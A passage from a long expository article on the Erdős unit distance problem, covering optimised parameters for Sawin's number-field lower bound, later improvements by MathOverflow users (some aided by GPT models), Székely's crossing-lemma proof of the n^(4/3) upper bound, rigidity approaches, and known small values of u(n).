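The powers range from 50 for the prime 2 down to 6 for the five largest primes, and R is 72. Raising k_p by 1 increases both N and D, so it helps only if the ratio of the two increases is greater than δ. For the prime 2, going from 49 to 50 gives a ratio of 0.01429, and going from 50 to 51 gives 0.01401. The final δ lies between these two ratios, so 50 is the best power for the prime 2.

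With these choices, the auxiliary primes contribute 9.672 to N. The terms with P subtract 6.195, and the remaining terms add 0.405, which gives N = 3.8822. Since D = 275.055,

δ = 3.8822/275.055 = 0.014114.

So each increase of f by 1 multiplies the guaranteed number of pairs per point by about 2,355 and the upper bound on the number of points by about 10^239. The constant C in the theorem is 32P, or about 2 × 10^17, and does not affect the exponent.

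### Better parameters

Sawin chose his primes without much optimisation and suggested a computer search for better ones. In his formula, adding an inert prime p with k_p = 1 increases N by ¼ log 2 and D by ½ log p. At δ = 0.0141, this is worthwhile for every p below about 4.6 × 10^10, but the tower criterion allows only 22 of these primes.

A larger set T of ramified primes allows more relations from auxiliary primes, because the limit on the number of relations grows with the square of the size of T. However, each prime q added to T lowers N by a little more than ⅛ log q. With 81 primes in T, the limit allows 1,518 such relations.

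On 21 May the blogger nor reached an exponent of 1.03172 in *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem*, using the first 81 odd primes. The blogger has no formal training in algebraic number theory, and GPT 5.5 Pro produced the construction and the proof with mild steering. A short script checks the arithmetic, including the tower criterion, whose two sides both equal exactly 1,600.

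A second set of parameters from GPT 5.5 Pro raised the exponent to 1.03185. It uses the first 74 odd primes, with 379 replaced by 631. The replacement makes P larger, but it also makes more of the useful auxiliary primes inert, and inert primes add only one relation each. On the same day, according to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a user called mlewko posted a bound of 1.03184 on the forum of Thomas Bloom's website. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced that bound too, with the same numbers of primes.

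| | ramified primes | auxiliary primes | of which split | N | D | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawin | 13 | 22 | 0 | 3.88 | 275.06 | 0.01411 |
| nor, first version | 81 | 1,264 | 254 | 168.75 | 5,319.59 | 0.03172 |
| nor, second version | 74 | 1,082 | 175 | 143.26 | 4,497.93 | 0.03185 |

The MathOverflow user spiderduckpig then improved mlewko's set T by swapping individual primes. Replacing 347 and 353 with 503 and 601 gave an exponent of 1.03188. The next day, replacing 337, 349 and 373 with 389, 443 and 587 gave 1.03190.

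By then, little more could be gained this way, because large primes stop helping as δ rises. At δ = 0.0319, a new inert prime helps only if it is below about 52,000, and a prime that splits takes up twice as much room in the criterion as an inert one.

*Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, June 2026) turned the search into an integer optimisation problem with public code. The program first reproduced Sawin's value, then kept his 13 ramified primes and looked for better auxiliary primes, powers and radius. A simple greedy search reached δ = 0.01517 by replacing the eight primes from 5 to 29 with eight inert primes between 191 and 263. This makes sense because a ramified prime takes up as much room in the criterion as an inert one, but its contribution to N is divided by 2.

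With 13 ramified primes, an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines good solutions, reached δ = 0.01526 in under ten minutes on an ordinary computer. That improves Sawin's δ by only about 8 percent. When Emmerich and Cordella used the same program with 67 ramified primes, the exponent rose above 1.031.

Emmerich did this without knowing of the better bounds on MathOverflow and added them to a later version. The program checks that suitable fields exist but does not produce coordinates for any of the points. To get coordinates, someone would have to compute an actual field high enough in the tower, which is much harder.

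### Changes to the argument

On 22 May, spiderduckpig raised the exponent to 1.03335, the first improvement that needed more than new parameters. It changes the test for an infinite tower. Sawin's test counts all relations equally, while the new version, like the finer test that Hajir and colleagues used, gives less weight to relations that affect only long words. It identifies these relations with a ranking of the group's elements called a weighted Zassenhaus filtration.

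Later that day, another MathOverflow user, Naslund, combined this test with three changes of his own and reached 1.03447:

- He found a better bound on the relative class number. It depends on the value of an L-function at 1, which he estimated with a zeta function attached to T. Sawin had named this bound as one that analytic number theory might improve.
- He used the overlap of two spheres to sharpen the estimate of how often both ends of a step lie in the point set.
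- He sharpened the pigeonhole step with the narrow class group, a version of the class group that keeps track of signs in the real embeddings.

Naslund worked partly with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. About two days later, he corrected the optimisation to make full use of the third change, which gave 1.03467 with 48 ramified primes.

Naslund's next revision, around 25 May, replaced the packing bound on the number of points with one that uses the covolume, the volume of space per lattice point. The packing bound can be far too high because the packed balls may leave much of the space empty. With 39 ramified primes, the new bound gives an exponent of 1.03583. He says this part of the argument is now essentially optimal.

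Terence Tao's early July post on What's new still lists Naslund's result as the record and gives the known range for the exponent's excess over 1 as 0.03583 to 1/3. Emmerich mentions MathOverflow updates from June that raise the lower end of this range above 0.036, but does not describe their arguments. Tseng's lower bound of 1.03159 on the exponent, posted on 25 May, is slightly weaker but holds for every sufficiently large n.

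Most of the progress since Sawin's paper has come from better parameters, which raised δ from 0.0141 to 0.0319. Changes to the argument had added another 0.0039 by the end of May. Naslund's δ is a little more than a tenth of the 1/3 that the 1984 upper bound allows.

### The ceiling on the method

Thomas Bloom asked how large an exponent this argument could possibly give. Sawin's answer, Proposition 15, is that it can never exceed

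1 + 1/4.116 = 1.24295….

This covers every choice of CM fields, primes, powers and window in his two main lemmas. One gives elements of equal squared length, and the other turns them into a planar point set.

The proof uses the general formula for δ, before Sawin chooses particular fields. To show that δ is below 1/c, it is enough to show that c times the numerator minus the denominator is negative. Sawin makes every term as favourable as possible. He sets the relative class number to 1, its smallest possible value. A field F of degree f has at most f prime ideals above any prime p, each with norm at least p, so he counts every prime as if it split completely. He then picks the best power for each prime and the best radius, which is R = c + 1.

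For c = 4.116, only the seven primes up to 17 are worth using, because each larger prime subtracts more from the total than it adds. The best powers are 5 for the prime 2, 3 for the prime 3, 2 for the prime 5, and 1 for each of 7, 11, 13 and 17. The total is about −0.00105, so δ must be below 1/4.116.

To approach this ceiling, we would need fields of ever higher degree in which all the primes up to 17 split completely, or nearly so, while the relative class number hardly grows. These requirements probably conflict, because Ellenberg and Venkatesh's argument suggests that many small split primes force the class number to be large.

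A good lower bound on the relative class numbers of such fields would therefore lower the ceiling. Sawin suggests looking for one with the methods of Ellenberg and Venkatesh or with L-functions. He considers such lower bounds more subtle than upper bounds because of Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1 that could make relative class numbers unusually small. The generalised Riemann hypothesis would rule them out. Sawin notes that a ceiling proved under that hypothesis would still be useful, because the argument could exceed it only if the hypothesis were false.

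The AI Vaults' *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained* gives a lower ceiling of about 1.2143, without a calculation. That figure would require c to be about 4.67, but Sawin's estimates stop working just above 4.116. The script by nor also checks the inequality at c = 4.116 and gets the same small negative number.

The ceiling applies only to the number of unit distances that this argument can guarantee, not to u(n). The point sets it produces may contain more, and completely different sets may do better. Even within the number-field approach, the figure of 1.243 depends on the two lemmas in Sawin's form. Naslund has since sharpened both, so the ceiling would have to be recalculated for his version.

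## The upper bound of order n^(4/3)

Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter's upper bound of 4/3 on the growth exponent has not changed since 1984, although the lower bound has risen several times since May. In 1997 László Székely found a one-page proof of the upper bound. Like the proof of Erdős's weaker 1946 bound, it starts from the fact that two different unit circles meet in at most two points.

### Erdős's bound

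Each of the n points is the centre of a unit circle. Two points are at distance 1 exactly when each lies on the other's circle. If a point has d neighbours at distance 1, then d of these n circles pass through it, so d(d − 1)/2 pairs of circles meet there. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of circles, and each pair meets in at most two points. The sum of d(d − 1)/2 over all the points is therefore at most n(n − 1).

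In the regular hexagon with its centre, the centre has six neighbours, which form 15 pairs, and each corner has three neighbours, which form 3 pairs. The total is 15 + 6 · 3 = 33 pairs, and the limit for seven points is 42.

The average number of neighbours is 2u(n)/n, since every pair gives a neighbour to both of its points. For a given average, the sum is smallest when all points have equally many neighbours, so

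u(n) · (2u(n)/n − 1) ≤ n(n − 1).

For large n, this bound on u(n) is about n^(3/2)/√2, or roughly 707 pairs per point for a million points. For seven points it is 14, while the true value of u(7) is 12.

David Eppstein gives the same argument in terms of graphs in *Non-coplanar unit distances*, a post on his blog 11011110. The graph of unit distances cannot contain K₂,₃, in which two points have three common neighbours, and the bound then follows from the Kővári–Sós–Turán theorem.

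The counting argument uses only the fact that two unit circles share at most two points, and its n^(3/2) bound has the right order in some other settings where that fact holds. One such setting consists of all pairs (x, y) of remainders modulo an odd prime p, with two pairs counted as a unit apart if the squares of their coordinate differences add up to 1 modulo p. Two "circles" still share at most two points, and each circle has p − 1 or p + 1 points. The n = p² points therefore have about n^(3/2)/2 unit-distance pairs. To get an exponent below 3/2, a proof has to use some property of the real plane. Székely's proof uses the fact that a network with many edges must have many crossings when drawn in the plane.

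### Székely's proof

Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. It again uses the n unit circles, treating the points as the vertices of a network and the arcs between consecutive points on a circle as its edges. A circle with d points on it has d arcs, so there are 2u(n) arcs in total. Arcs cross only where two circles meet, so there are at most n(n − 1) crossings.

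The hexagon with its centre has 24 arcs, six on the circle around the centre and three on each of the other six circles.

Next we need a lower bound on the number of crossings. By Euler's formula, a network on n vertices without crossings has at most 3n − 6 edges. If a drawing has e edges and c crossings, removing one edge at each crossing leaves a network without crossings, so c is at least e − 3n. This bound is weak when e is large, but applying it to random samples of the vertices gives a much stronger one.

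Keep each vertex with probability p, and keep an edge only if both its ends survive. On average pn vertices and p²e edges remain. In a drawing with as few crossings as possible, two edges that cross have four different ends, so only p⁴c crossings remain on average. Applying the weak bound to the sample gives

p⁴c ≥ p²e − 3pn.

If e is at least 4n, we can choose p = 4n/e, and then

c ≥ e³/(64n²).

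This is the crossing lemma. With e = 100n, the weak bound guarantees 97n crossings and the lemma guarantees 15,625n.

The lemma allows only one edge between any two vertices, so we have to remove some arcs. First we discard every circle with at most two points on it, which removes at most 2n arcs. On the remaining circles, two arcs can still join the same two points, but never more than two, because at most two unit circles pass through both points. In the hexagon, two arcs join the centre to each corner. Keeping one arc for each joined pair leaves at least half the remaining arcs, so the graph has at least u(n) − n edges.

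Comparing the two estimates for the number of crossings gives

(u(n) − n)³/(64n²) ≤ n²,

and therefore

u(n) ≤ 4n^(4/3) + n.

If there are fewer than 4n edges, the lemma does not apply, but the bound still holds. Otherwise, the circles cross at most n² times, and by the lemma the number of crossings is at least the cube of the number of edges divided by a constant multiple of n². The cube is therefore at most of order n⁴, so the number of edges is at most of order n^(4/3).

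### The constant

In *Improved constant factor for the unit distance problem*, Ágoston and Pálvölgyi (2020) lowered the constant in front of n^(4/3) to about 2.08. The best previous explicit constant they knew of was 8, from a cruder use of Székely's argument.

Part of the gain comes from Eyal Ackerman's version of the crossing lemma, which has 29 in place of 64 when e is at least 6.95n. The rest comes mainly from keeping the double arcs. Let H₁ be the network with one arc for every joined pair, and let H₂ contain only the pairs joined by two arcs. For each of these pairs, a coin toss decides which arc to draw. A crossing between two arcs from double pairs survives with probability 1/4 in H₁ and also in H₂. Every other crossing can survive only in H₁. On average, then, the crossings in H₁ plus three times those in H₂ total at most the original number of crossings. Applying the crossing lemma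 to both networks with this bound gives 2.08.

The 2022 journal version lowers the constant to 1.94. Morrison's *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound* cites that version for the best constant. For a million points, this allows at most 194 pairs per point.

Erdős's count gives a better bound for small sets, and in the 2020 version the new bound improves on it only from about 600 points. Neither bound is sharp for small n. For 22 points, a refined form of Erdős's count gave an upper bound of 72 unit distances, which the computer search by Alexeev, Mixon and Parshall later reduced to 61.

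### Curves for which 4/3 is the right exponent

Several groups have found new proofs of the 1984 bound by quite different methods, and all reached the same exponent. Pach, Raz and Solymosi explain why in *Erdős's Unit Distance Problem and Rigidity*. Counting unit distances among n points amounts to counting incidences between n points and n unit circles, where an incidence is a point lying on a circle. Szemerédi and Trotter showed that the maximum number of incidences between n points and n lines is of order n^(4/3), so a method that works equally well for lines cannot give a smaller exponent for circles. All the known methods work for lines except one by János Pach and Gábor Tardos, which also applies to other curves for which n^(4/3) is optimal.

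In his post on What's new, Terence Tao gives an example that looks more like the original problem. He replaces the unit circle with the parabola y = x² and counts pairs of points whose difference lies on it. The points are the whole-number points in a rectangle with k columns and k² rows, so n = k³. For every non-zero whole number a between −k and k, the step (a, a²) leads from many of these points to others. With k = 100 there are a million points and 82,335,000 such pairs, or about 82 per point, compared with 25 per point for the best circle in the 1,000 by 1,000 grid. As k grows, the number of pairs approaches (5/6) · n^(4/3).

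Two shifted copies of the parabola meet at most once, so Székely's proof applies to them and gives an upper bound of the same order. The parabola problem can be restated as the line problem, because subtracting x² from the second coordinate of every point turns each shifted parabola into a straight line.

A parabola is not the unit circle of any metric, but according to *Problem #90*, Pavel Valtr constructed a metric on the plane and sets of n points with at least a constant times n^(4/3) unit distances. The 1984 proof covers this metric too, so that proof alone cannot give a smaller exponent.

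We can build a norm with this property from two pieces of parabola. The curves y = 1 − x² and y = x² − 1, for x between −1 and 1, enclose a lens that is convex and symmetric about the origin, so the lens boundary is the unit circle of a norm. For each whole number a between −k and k, the vector

(a/k, 1 − a²/k²)

has length 1 in this norm. All these vectors have first coordinates that are multiples of 1/k and second coordinates that are multiples of 1/k². In a box of width 1 and height 2 there are about 2k³ points of this kind, and they have more than k⁴ unit-distance pairs, or about 0.46 · n^(4/3).

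Two shifted copies of the lens boundary meet in at most two points, as ordinary unit circles do. Every step of Székely's proof works for the lens, and so does Erdős's count. Any proof of a smaller exponent for Euclidean distance must therefore use a property of the circle that the lens lacks.

One difference between the lens norm and Euclidean distance is how many steps of equal length a lattice can have. In the lens norm, a set of n points from a plane lattice can have about n^(1/3) different unit steps, while under Euclidean distance the number of equally long steps in a square grid of n points grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. But the counterexample's point sets do not come from plane lattices, so the limit for square grids does not by itself give an upper bound for arbitrary point sets.

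### Typical norms

The lens norm allows unusually many unit distances. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann proved that for most norms, n points have at most n log₂ n pairs at distance 1. The copying trick gives half as many pairs for every norm, since it only requires shifting a set by vectors of length 1, so the maximum for most norms is of order n log n.

A set of points can have many unit distances only if many sums of unit vectors coincide. The grid has 64 steps of length √32045, all whole-number combinations of the same two vectors, so it can use all 64 without needing many more points. In the copying trick, each new direction doubles the set because it usually has no such relation to the earlier ones. Under a typical norm, unit vectors have too few of these relations to give many more unit distances than the copying trick does.

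The growth exponent is thus 1 for most norms and 4/3 for the lens. The counterexample shows that the Euclidean exponent is above 1, but gives no reason to think it is as high as 4/3.

### Following the proof backwards

One way to attack the bound is to suppose that some set has about n^(4/3) unit-distance pairs and look for a contradiction. Székely's estimates would have to be sharp up to constant factors for such a set. Senger works out that nearly all arcs would then have about n^(2/3) crossings, and a fixed share of the points would have at least about n^(1/3) neighbours each. For a million points, ignoring constants, that means circles with 100 points on them and arcs with 10,000 crossings.

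The crossings also show where other points lie. Let q and r be consecutive points on the circle around p. The circle around another point x crosses the arc between q and r when x is within distance 1 of exactly one of them. So x lies in one of the two crescents between the unit circles around q and r, which Senger calls lunes. For many points p, about n^(1/3) of these pairs of crescents must each contain about n^(2/3) points of the set.

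Senger then restricts the set to two small squares whose centres are 1 apart and removes points that are too close together on a circle, while keeping a fixed share of the unit distances. Let ε be the smallest remaining gap along a relevant arc, with endpoints x and y. The lune between their circles is very thin but should still contain about n^(2/3) points. He hoped this crowding would force another pair of points closer than ε along some arc, contradicting the choice of ε.

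The attack stops there, because he has estimates for the distances between points on neighbouring arcs but no argument that produces the closer pair. He did most of this work between 2015 and 2021 and essentially abandoned it when he saw a 2023 paper by Nets Katz and Olivine Silier, whose results appeared significantly stronger than his. He made it public in May 2026 because of renewed interest in the problem. His hope had some basis, since a similar approach had already improved a bound for distinct dot products.

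However, in the same paper, Senger also proves a close analogue of the structural part for points and lines. Some sets of points and lines do reach n^(4/3), so these counts cannot lead to a contradiction by themselves. His final distance estimate doesn't help much either. If two short arcs of lengths α and β leave a point at a small angle θ, he finds that their far ends are about |α − β| or αθ apart, whichever is larger. The same is true of a triangle with straight sides. Completing the attack would probably require a finer property of circles.

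### Rigid frameworks

Pach, Raz and Solymosi propose looking for that property in rigidity theory. A framework is a set of points joined by bars of fixed length. It is rigid if every small movement that preserves the bars' lengths also preserves all the other distances between points. A triangle is rigid, but a rhombus made of four bars is not.

Their structure theorem applies to a set of n points with at least n^(4/3)/h unit-distance pairs, where h is a function that grows slowly with n. They cut the plane twice along curves defined by polynomials and find at least about n^(2/3)/h⁵ small, dense pieces of the unit-distance graph. Each piece has two sides of at most about h⁶ points, with at least about h⁷ unit distances between them. The pieces share no points on one side, and on the other side their points all come from the same set P′, which has only about n^(1/3) · h⁴ points.

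A piece with N = h⁶ points on each side therefore has about N^(7/6) bars. Pach and colleagues conjecture that every framework with N points and at least about N^(7/6) bars contains a rigid part with at least four points if no point has all its neighbours on one line.

If the conjecture is true, the rest is a counting argument:

1. Every piece contains a rigid part. When h grows slowly enough, these parts have far fewer possible shapes than there are pieces, so a large number of them are congruent.
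2. Choose two corresponding points on the P′ side of each congruent part. They are always the same distance a apart.
3. A given pair of points in P′ can serve only a few of the parts. Once those two points are fixed, rigidity leaves two positions for the rest, and the parts have no points in common on the other side.
4. So the distance a occurs in P′ nearly n^(2/3) times. But P′ has only about n^(1/3) points, and by the 1984 bound no distance can occur among them more than about n^(4/9) times.

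The contradiction disappears once h is about (log n)^(1/12), because the number of shapes is then too large. The conjecture would therefore give

u(n) = O(n^(4/3)/(log n)^(1/12)).

This would be the first improvement in the bound's order in more than forty years, but it would leave the exponent at 4/3. Even for n = 10^100, (log n)^(1/12) is only about 1.6.

Proving the conjecture looks hard. Orit Raz and József Solymosi proved a theorem of this type for frameworks whose number of bars exceeds N^(3/2) by a fixed power of N. Erdős's bound shows that unit-distance frameworks never have that many bars when N is large, so the theorem does not apply to them. It is also unclear how far the exponent 3/2 can be lowered. The conclusion is false for some frameworks with fewer than about N log N bars, which leaves a wide range between N log N and N^(3/2).

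The approach can at least make use of a property specific to Euclidean distance. Cutting the plane with polynomials works for lines and parabolas as well as circles, so whatever distinguishes circles has to come from the rigidity conjecture.

### Point sets with extra structure

Point sets that satisfy extra conditions have better upper bounds. If the points are spread evenly and the repeated distance is much smaller than the diameter of the set, the exponent in the bound falls well below 4/3. The proof solves a continuous version of the problem and then transfers the result to finite sets. An arbitrary set may have dense clusters and large gaps, so this bound does not apply to u(n).

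Another approach restricts the directions of the unit distances instead of the positions of the points. Pach and colleagues note that some families of directions have upper bounds that match the grid. For example, Ryan Schwartz, Solymosi and Frank de Zeeuw studied pairs whose connecting line forms an angle of a rational number of degrees with a fixed axis. As complex numbers, steps of length 1 in these directions are roots of unity. The counterexample does not contradict their result, because most of its steps come from fractions in a number field that are not roots of unity.

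### The search for a smaller exponent since May

In June, the catalogue page *Erdős unit distance exponent* still listed 4/3 as the best upper bound. In July, Tao wrote that it "seems extremely difficult to improve this upper bound".

Morrison also set the 1984 bound as a challenge for formal proof on the Lean website. The challenge was still unsolved in June, although the bound's proof on paper is far shorter than the disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

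AI has continued to produce results in neighbouring areas. In October, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had produced 372 results that resolved or made substantial progress on open problems, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The following month, *On the proof of Falconer distance conjecture* (Inami, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a simplified proof of that conjecture, based on the main idea in a recent OpenAI release. In the plane, Falconer's conjecture says that if a compact set has dimension greater than 1, the distances between its points form a set of positive length. The conjecture concerns how many different distances occur, not how often one repeats, so it gives no new bound on u(n). As of early December 2026, no proof of an exponent below 4/3 is known.

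### What mathematicians expect

Before May, most experts expected the growth exponent to be 1. No comparable consensus has replaced that view. In the collection by Alon and colleagues, none of the nine mathematicians suggests a new value.

Morrison's notes to the Lean challenge come closest to a prediction, describing the matching lower bound as "widely conjectured to lie much closer to the upper bound". The notes cite nobody who holds this view, and their only support for it is a link to the disproof, which shows only that the exponent is greater than 1.

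Sawin calls his own exponent "certainly not optimal", which is a judgement about his construction. His method can give an exponent of at most 1.243. Neither statement is a prediction of the true exponent.

Senger, Pach, Raz and Solymosi all set out to show that no set reaches n^(4/3), but proving this would not necessarily settle the exponent. For example, if u(n) were n^(4/3)/log n, it would fall below any positive constant multiple of n^(4/3) for large n, but its growth exponent would still be exactly 4/3.

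## Which numbers of points the result covers

The growth exponent is a limit superior, so it exceeds 1 if there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, for infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1+ε) unit-distance pairs. OpenAI proved this, but proved nothing about the values of n in between.

In principle, the good values of n could be extremely rare. Suppose the next good set after one with n points had 2^n points. For N just below 2^n, we could combine many separate copies of the smaller set, but each point would still have only about n^ε pairs, or roughly (log₂ N)^ε. The copying trick gives more than that, ½ log₂ N pairs per point, and the grid gives more still. The theorem alone therefore allows u(N) to fall back to the grid's rate over long stretches.

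Copies are more useful when the gaps are shorter. If N is at most n², then n^ε is at least N^(ε/2), so copies of one good set cover every N from n to n², with ε/2 in place of ε in the exponent.

### Halving the degree

Thomas Bloom asked how dense the set of n covered by the result is. Sawin answers in Remark 13 by showing that every large power of 2 is the degree of one of his fields.

Each of Sawin's real fields F has a Galois group whose order is a power of 2. Such a group always contains a symmetry of order 2 that commutes with all the others, and the numbers it leaves unchanged form a field of half the degree. Sawin picks a symmetry that also leaves the square roots of the ramified primes unchanged, so the smaller field keeps every property the proof needs. We can repeat this until we reach the field generated by those square roots. Sawin uses 13 ramified primes, so every power of 2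 from 2^13 = 8,192 upwards is the degree of a suitable field.

A field F of degree d gives a set of at most X^d points with at least X^(δd) unit-distance pairs per point, up to a constant factor. For Sawin's parameters, X is about 10^239 and δ, the excess of the exponent over 1, is 0.014114. Given a large N, let d be the largest power of 2 for which X^d is at most N. Then X^(2d) is greater than N, so X^d is greater than √N. The set therefore has at most N points and at least about N^(δ/2) unit-distance pairs per point.

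For example, when N = 10^(10^9), the degree 2^22 is slightly too large, because X^d would have about 1.002 billion digits and exceed N. We have to use 2^21, which makes X^d only about N^0.501. This is close to the worst case, and the result guarantees about N^0.0071 pairs per point.

The set may have far fewer than N points. By the 1984 upper bound, a set of n points has at most a constant times n^(1/3) pairs per point, so n must be at least about N^(3δ/2), or N^0.021. This is a weak guarantee, but it doesn't matter if we fill up the remaining room with copies:

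1. Let the set have n points and r unit-distance pairs per point, where r is at least N^(δ/2)/C for a constant C.
2. Let q be N/n rounded down, and place q copies of the set so far apart that they don't overlap. Together they have qn points and at least qnr pairs.
3. Fewer than n points are left over. Since n is at most qn, the copies contain more than half of the N points. The leftover points can go anywhere.
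4. The whole set therefore has more than N^(1+δ/2)/(2C) pairs.

So u(N) is at least of order N^(1+δ/2) for every large N. With Sawin's δ, the exponent is about 1.007.

Sawin's own conclusion is about the full exponent 1 + δ. Each of his sets reaches it, and so does a random subset with at least half the points, because it keeps about a quarter or more of the unit-distance pairs. This gives at least about N^0.021 values of n up to N for which the full exponent is reached, or around 10^21 values when N = 10^1000. The share of n that Remark 13 covers at the full exponent therefore tends to zero.

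### Tseng's bound for every large n

Tseng's bound, which *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists among the MathOverflow results of May, loses much less. For all sufficiently large n,

u(n) ≥ n^1.03158935/(128 · P₈₉),

where P₈₉ is the product of the first 89 odd primes. The divisor is about 3 × 10^194, but it has no effect on the exponent. According to the catalogue, Tseng uses Sawin's construction as a black box and adds a finer selection of prime ideals, a knapsack model and a covering argument on a "dyadic circle".

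The argument in Remark 13 loses up to half of δ because it keeps the powers of the primes fixed while N grows from one suitable size to the next. We could instead keep the field fixed and use the extra room for higher powers of the same prime ideals. In Sawin's formula, the room per degree is the denominator D, which is 275 for his choice of powers. Since the degree can double between suitable sizes, this approach only has to work while D doubles.

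With Sawin's primes, reducing the power of 2 from 50 to 41, and the other powers to match, gives D ≈ 221 and δ ≈ 0.0138. Raising the power of 2 to 83, with matching changes, gives D ≈ 464 and δ ≈ 0.0128. Raising the powers one prime ideal at a time covers the values of D in between, where δ doesn't fall below about 0.0128. Every large N would then have an exponent of at least 1.0127, compared with 1.007 from the fixed powers.

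Tseng's constant is also consistent with this. It is four times the 32P in Sawin's theorem, with P now the product of 89 primes. Sawin counts each pair from both ends, which accounts for a factor of 2, and filling up with copies can lose another factor of 2.

The new lower bound therefore holds for all large n, not just for rare values. The ratio log u(n)/log n stays above 1.0315 for these n, but the known bounds don't show whether it converges.

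### When the new sets overtake the grid

"Sufficiently large" is a strong condition here. The grid has about n^(log 2/log log n) pairs per point, and the new sets have about n^δ. The two rates are equal when

log log n = log 2/δ.

For Sawin's δ of 0.0141, this is about 49, so n has roughly 9 × 10^20 digits. For Naslund's δ of 0.0358, it is about 19, and n has roughly 110 million digits.

These figures are rough because adding 1 to log log n multiplies the number of digits in n by about 2.7, so even small corrections to the grid rate matter. For a million points, the grid formula gives 38 pairs per point, while the best distance in the 1,000 by 1,000 grid, √160225, gives only about 26. The new sets may also contain many more unit distances than the proof guarantees.

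The second figure also may not correspond to any set that Naslund's construction produces. If his fields, like Sawin's, contain the square roots of all the ramified primes, his 39 primes make the degree at least 2^39, or about 5.5 × 10^11. The logarithm of the number of points grows in proportion to the degree, so log log n would be at least about 27 even for the smallest field. By this estimate, his smallest set would already beat the grid, but it would be much larger than the crossover figure indicates.

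Sawin's first set does not beat the grid. For degree 8,192, the bound on the number of points has about two million digits, and the proof guarantees around 10^27,600 unit-distance pairs per point. A grid with that many points would have around 10^88,500 per point. His guarantee exceeds the grid's count only when the degree reaches about 2^62.

Nobody can draw a winning set of this kind. In Sawin's case, the number of points is far too large even to write out, and they all lie in a disc of radius 72, so an accurate drawing would be solid black. The proof also doesn't give the points' coordinates. The web page *Erdős unit distance problem* interactively compares the grid with the new construction, but a note there describes the plotted dots as a "browser cartoon".

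### What is known for small n

Exact values of u(n) are known only up to n = 21. C. Schade found the values up to n = 14 in a 1993 thesis, and Ágoston and Pálvölgyi added u(15) in *An improved constant factor for the unit distance problem* (2020). The computer search by Alexeev and colleagues found the values for n = 16 to 21.

| n | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
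|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(n) | 14 | 18 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 41 | 43 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 57 |

The search treats a point set as a graph, with an edge for each unit-distance pair. There are about 2.6 × 10^32 graphs with 21 vertices and 57 edges. Only 149 of them contain none of 74 small graphs that can't occur among unit distances. In most of the 149, making every edge length 1 would force some unconnected pair of points to lie at distance 1 too. That would give 58 unit-distance pairs, which the search had already ruled out. This leaves 19 candidates, and only five of them can be drawn with all edges of length 1.

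For larger n, an upper bound on u(n − 1) gives an upper bound on u(n). If we delete a random point from a set of n points, each unit-distance pair remains with probability (n − 2)/n, so u(n) is at most n/(n − 2) times u(n − 1). Starting from u(22) ≤ 61 and rounding down at each step gives u(27) ≤ 90. The best known set of 27 points has 81 unit-distance pairs.

In *Diverse beam search to find densest-known planar unit distance graphs*, Engel, Hammond-Lee and colleagues (2024) searched the Moser lattice for sets of up to 100 points with many pairs one unit apart. This lattice consists of all sums of a point from one triangular lattice and a point from a copy rotated by about 33.6 degrees. Their program adds and removes points one at a time, keeps the sets with the most unit-distance pairs, and penalizes sets it has already visited. It finds all the densest graphs previously published for up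 to 30 points.

However, the Moser lattice has only 18 steps of length 1, so a set in it can have at most nine pairs per point, however large the set is. The best known small examples come from this lattice, but for large enough sets even the copying trick gives more pairs. Engel and colleagues tried some lattices with more unit steps but found nothing better at these sizes.

### Why finite ratios mislead

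The record for 27 points shows how misleading a small example can be about the growth exponent. The record can be reached with three equilateral triangles with side 1, turned at unrelated angles. All sums of one corner from each triangle give 27 different points. Each point has two neighbours for each triangle, or six in all, so there are 27 · 6/2 = 81 unit-distance pairs. The ratio log 81/log 27 is exactly 4/3, the best known upper bound on the exponent.

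With k triangles, the same construction gives n = 3^k points and k · 3^k = n log₃ n pairs, which is of order n log n, as with the copying trick. The ratio of the logarithm of the number of pairs to the logarithm of the number of points is 1 + (log₃ k)/k. This is largest at k = 3, falls to 1.21 for ten triangles and 1.04 for a hundred, and tends to 1 as k grows.

Small sets can have more than n^(4/3) unit distances. For 16 points, n^(4/3) is about 40.3, but u(16) is 41. This doesn't contradict the 1984 theorem, which allows a constant factor in front of n^(4/3).

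In some other problems, a single finite example settles whether an exponent is above 1. Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, gives a set of eight whole numbers with 26 different sums and 25 different differences. Lists of d numbers from this set have 26^d sums and 25^d differences, so for every d the number of sums equals the number of differences raised to the power log 26/log 25, about 1.012.

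When we add three triangles, the numbers of neighbours add rather than multiply. A step moves the corner of only one triangle, so each point has 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 neighbours. Moving all three corners at once would give 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 combinations, but those moves usually don't have length 1. The counterexample avoids this limit by using number fields, in which a step can change every coordinate at once and still have length 1 in the plane.

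The ratio of logarithms for a finite graph therefore does not measure the growth exponent, even when the graph is large. Rodis (2026), in *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane*, built a graph by computer with 2,411,001 points and 33,237,700 unit-distance pairs. The logarithm of the number of pairs divided by the logarithm of the number of points is 1.1785, which Rodis presents as surpassing the theoretical lower bounds. But a 1,552 by 1,552 square grid, with slightly fewer points, has 66,136,592 pairs at distance √32045, almost twice as many.

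Rodis also reports that the ratio levelled off at about 1.17 to 1.18 as the graph grew, and leaves open whether this would continue. It can't continue indefinitely with the same settings. The program uses twelve denominators for the coordinates, from 5 to 200, and all of them divide 237,133,000, so every point lies on one fixed square grid. That grid has exactly 2,268 steps of length 1, so no point can have more than 2,268 neighbours, and the ratio must eventually fall towards 1.

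## Other conjectures the construction refutes or leaves standing

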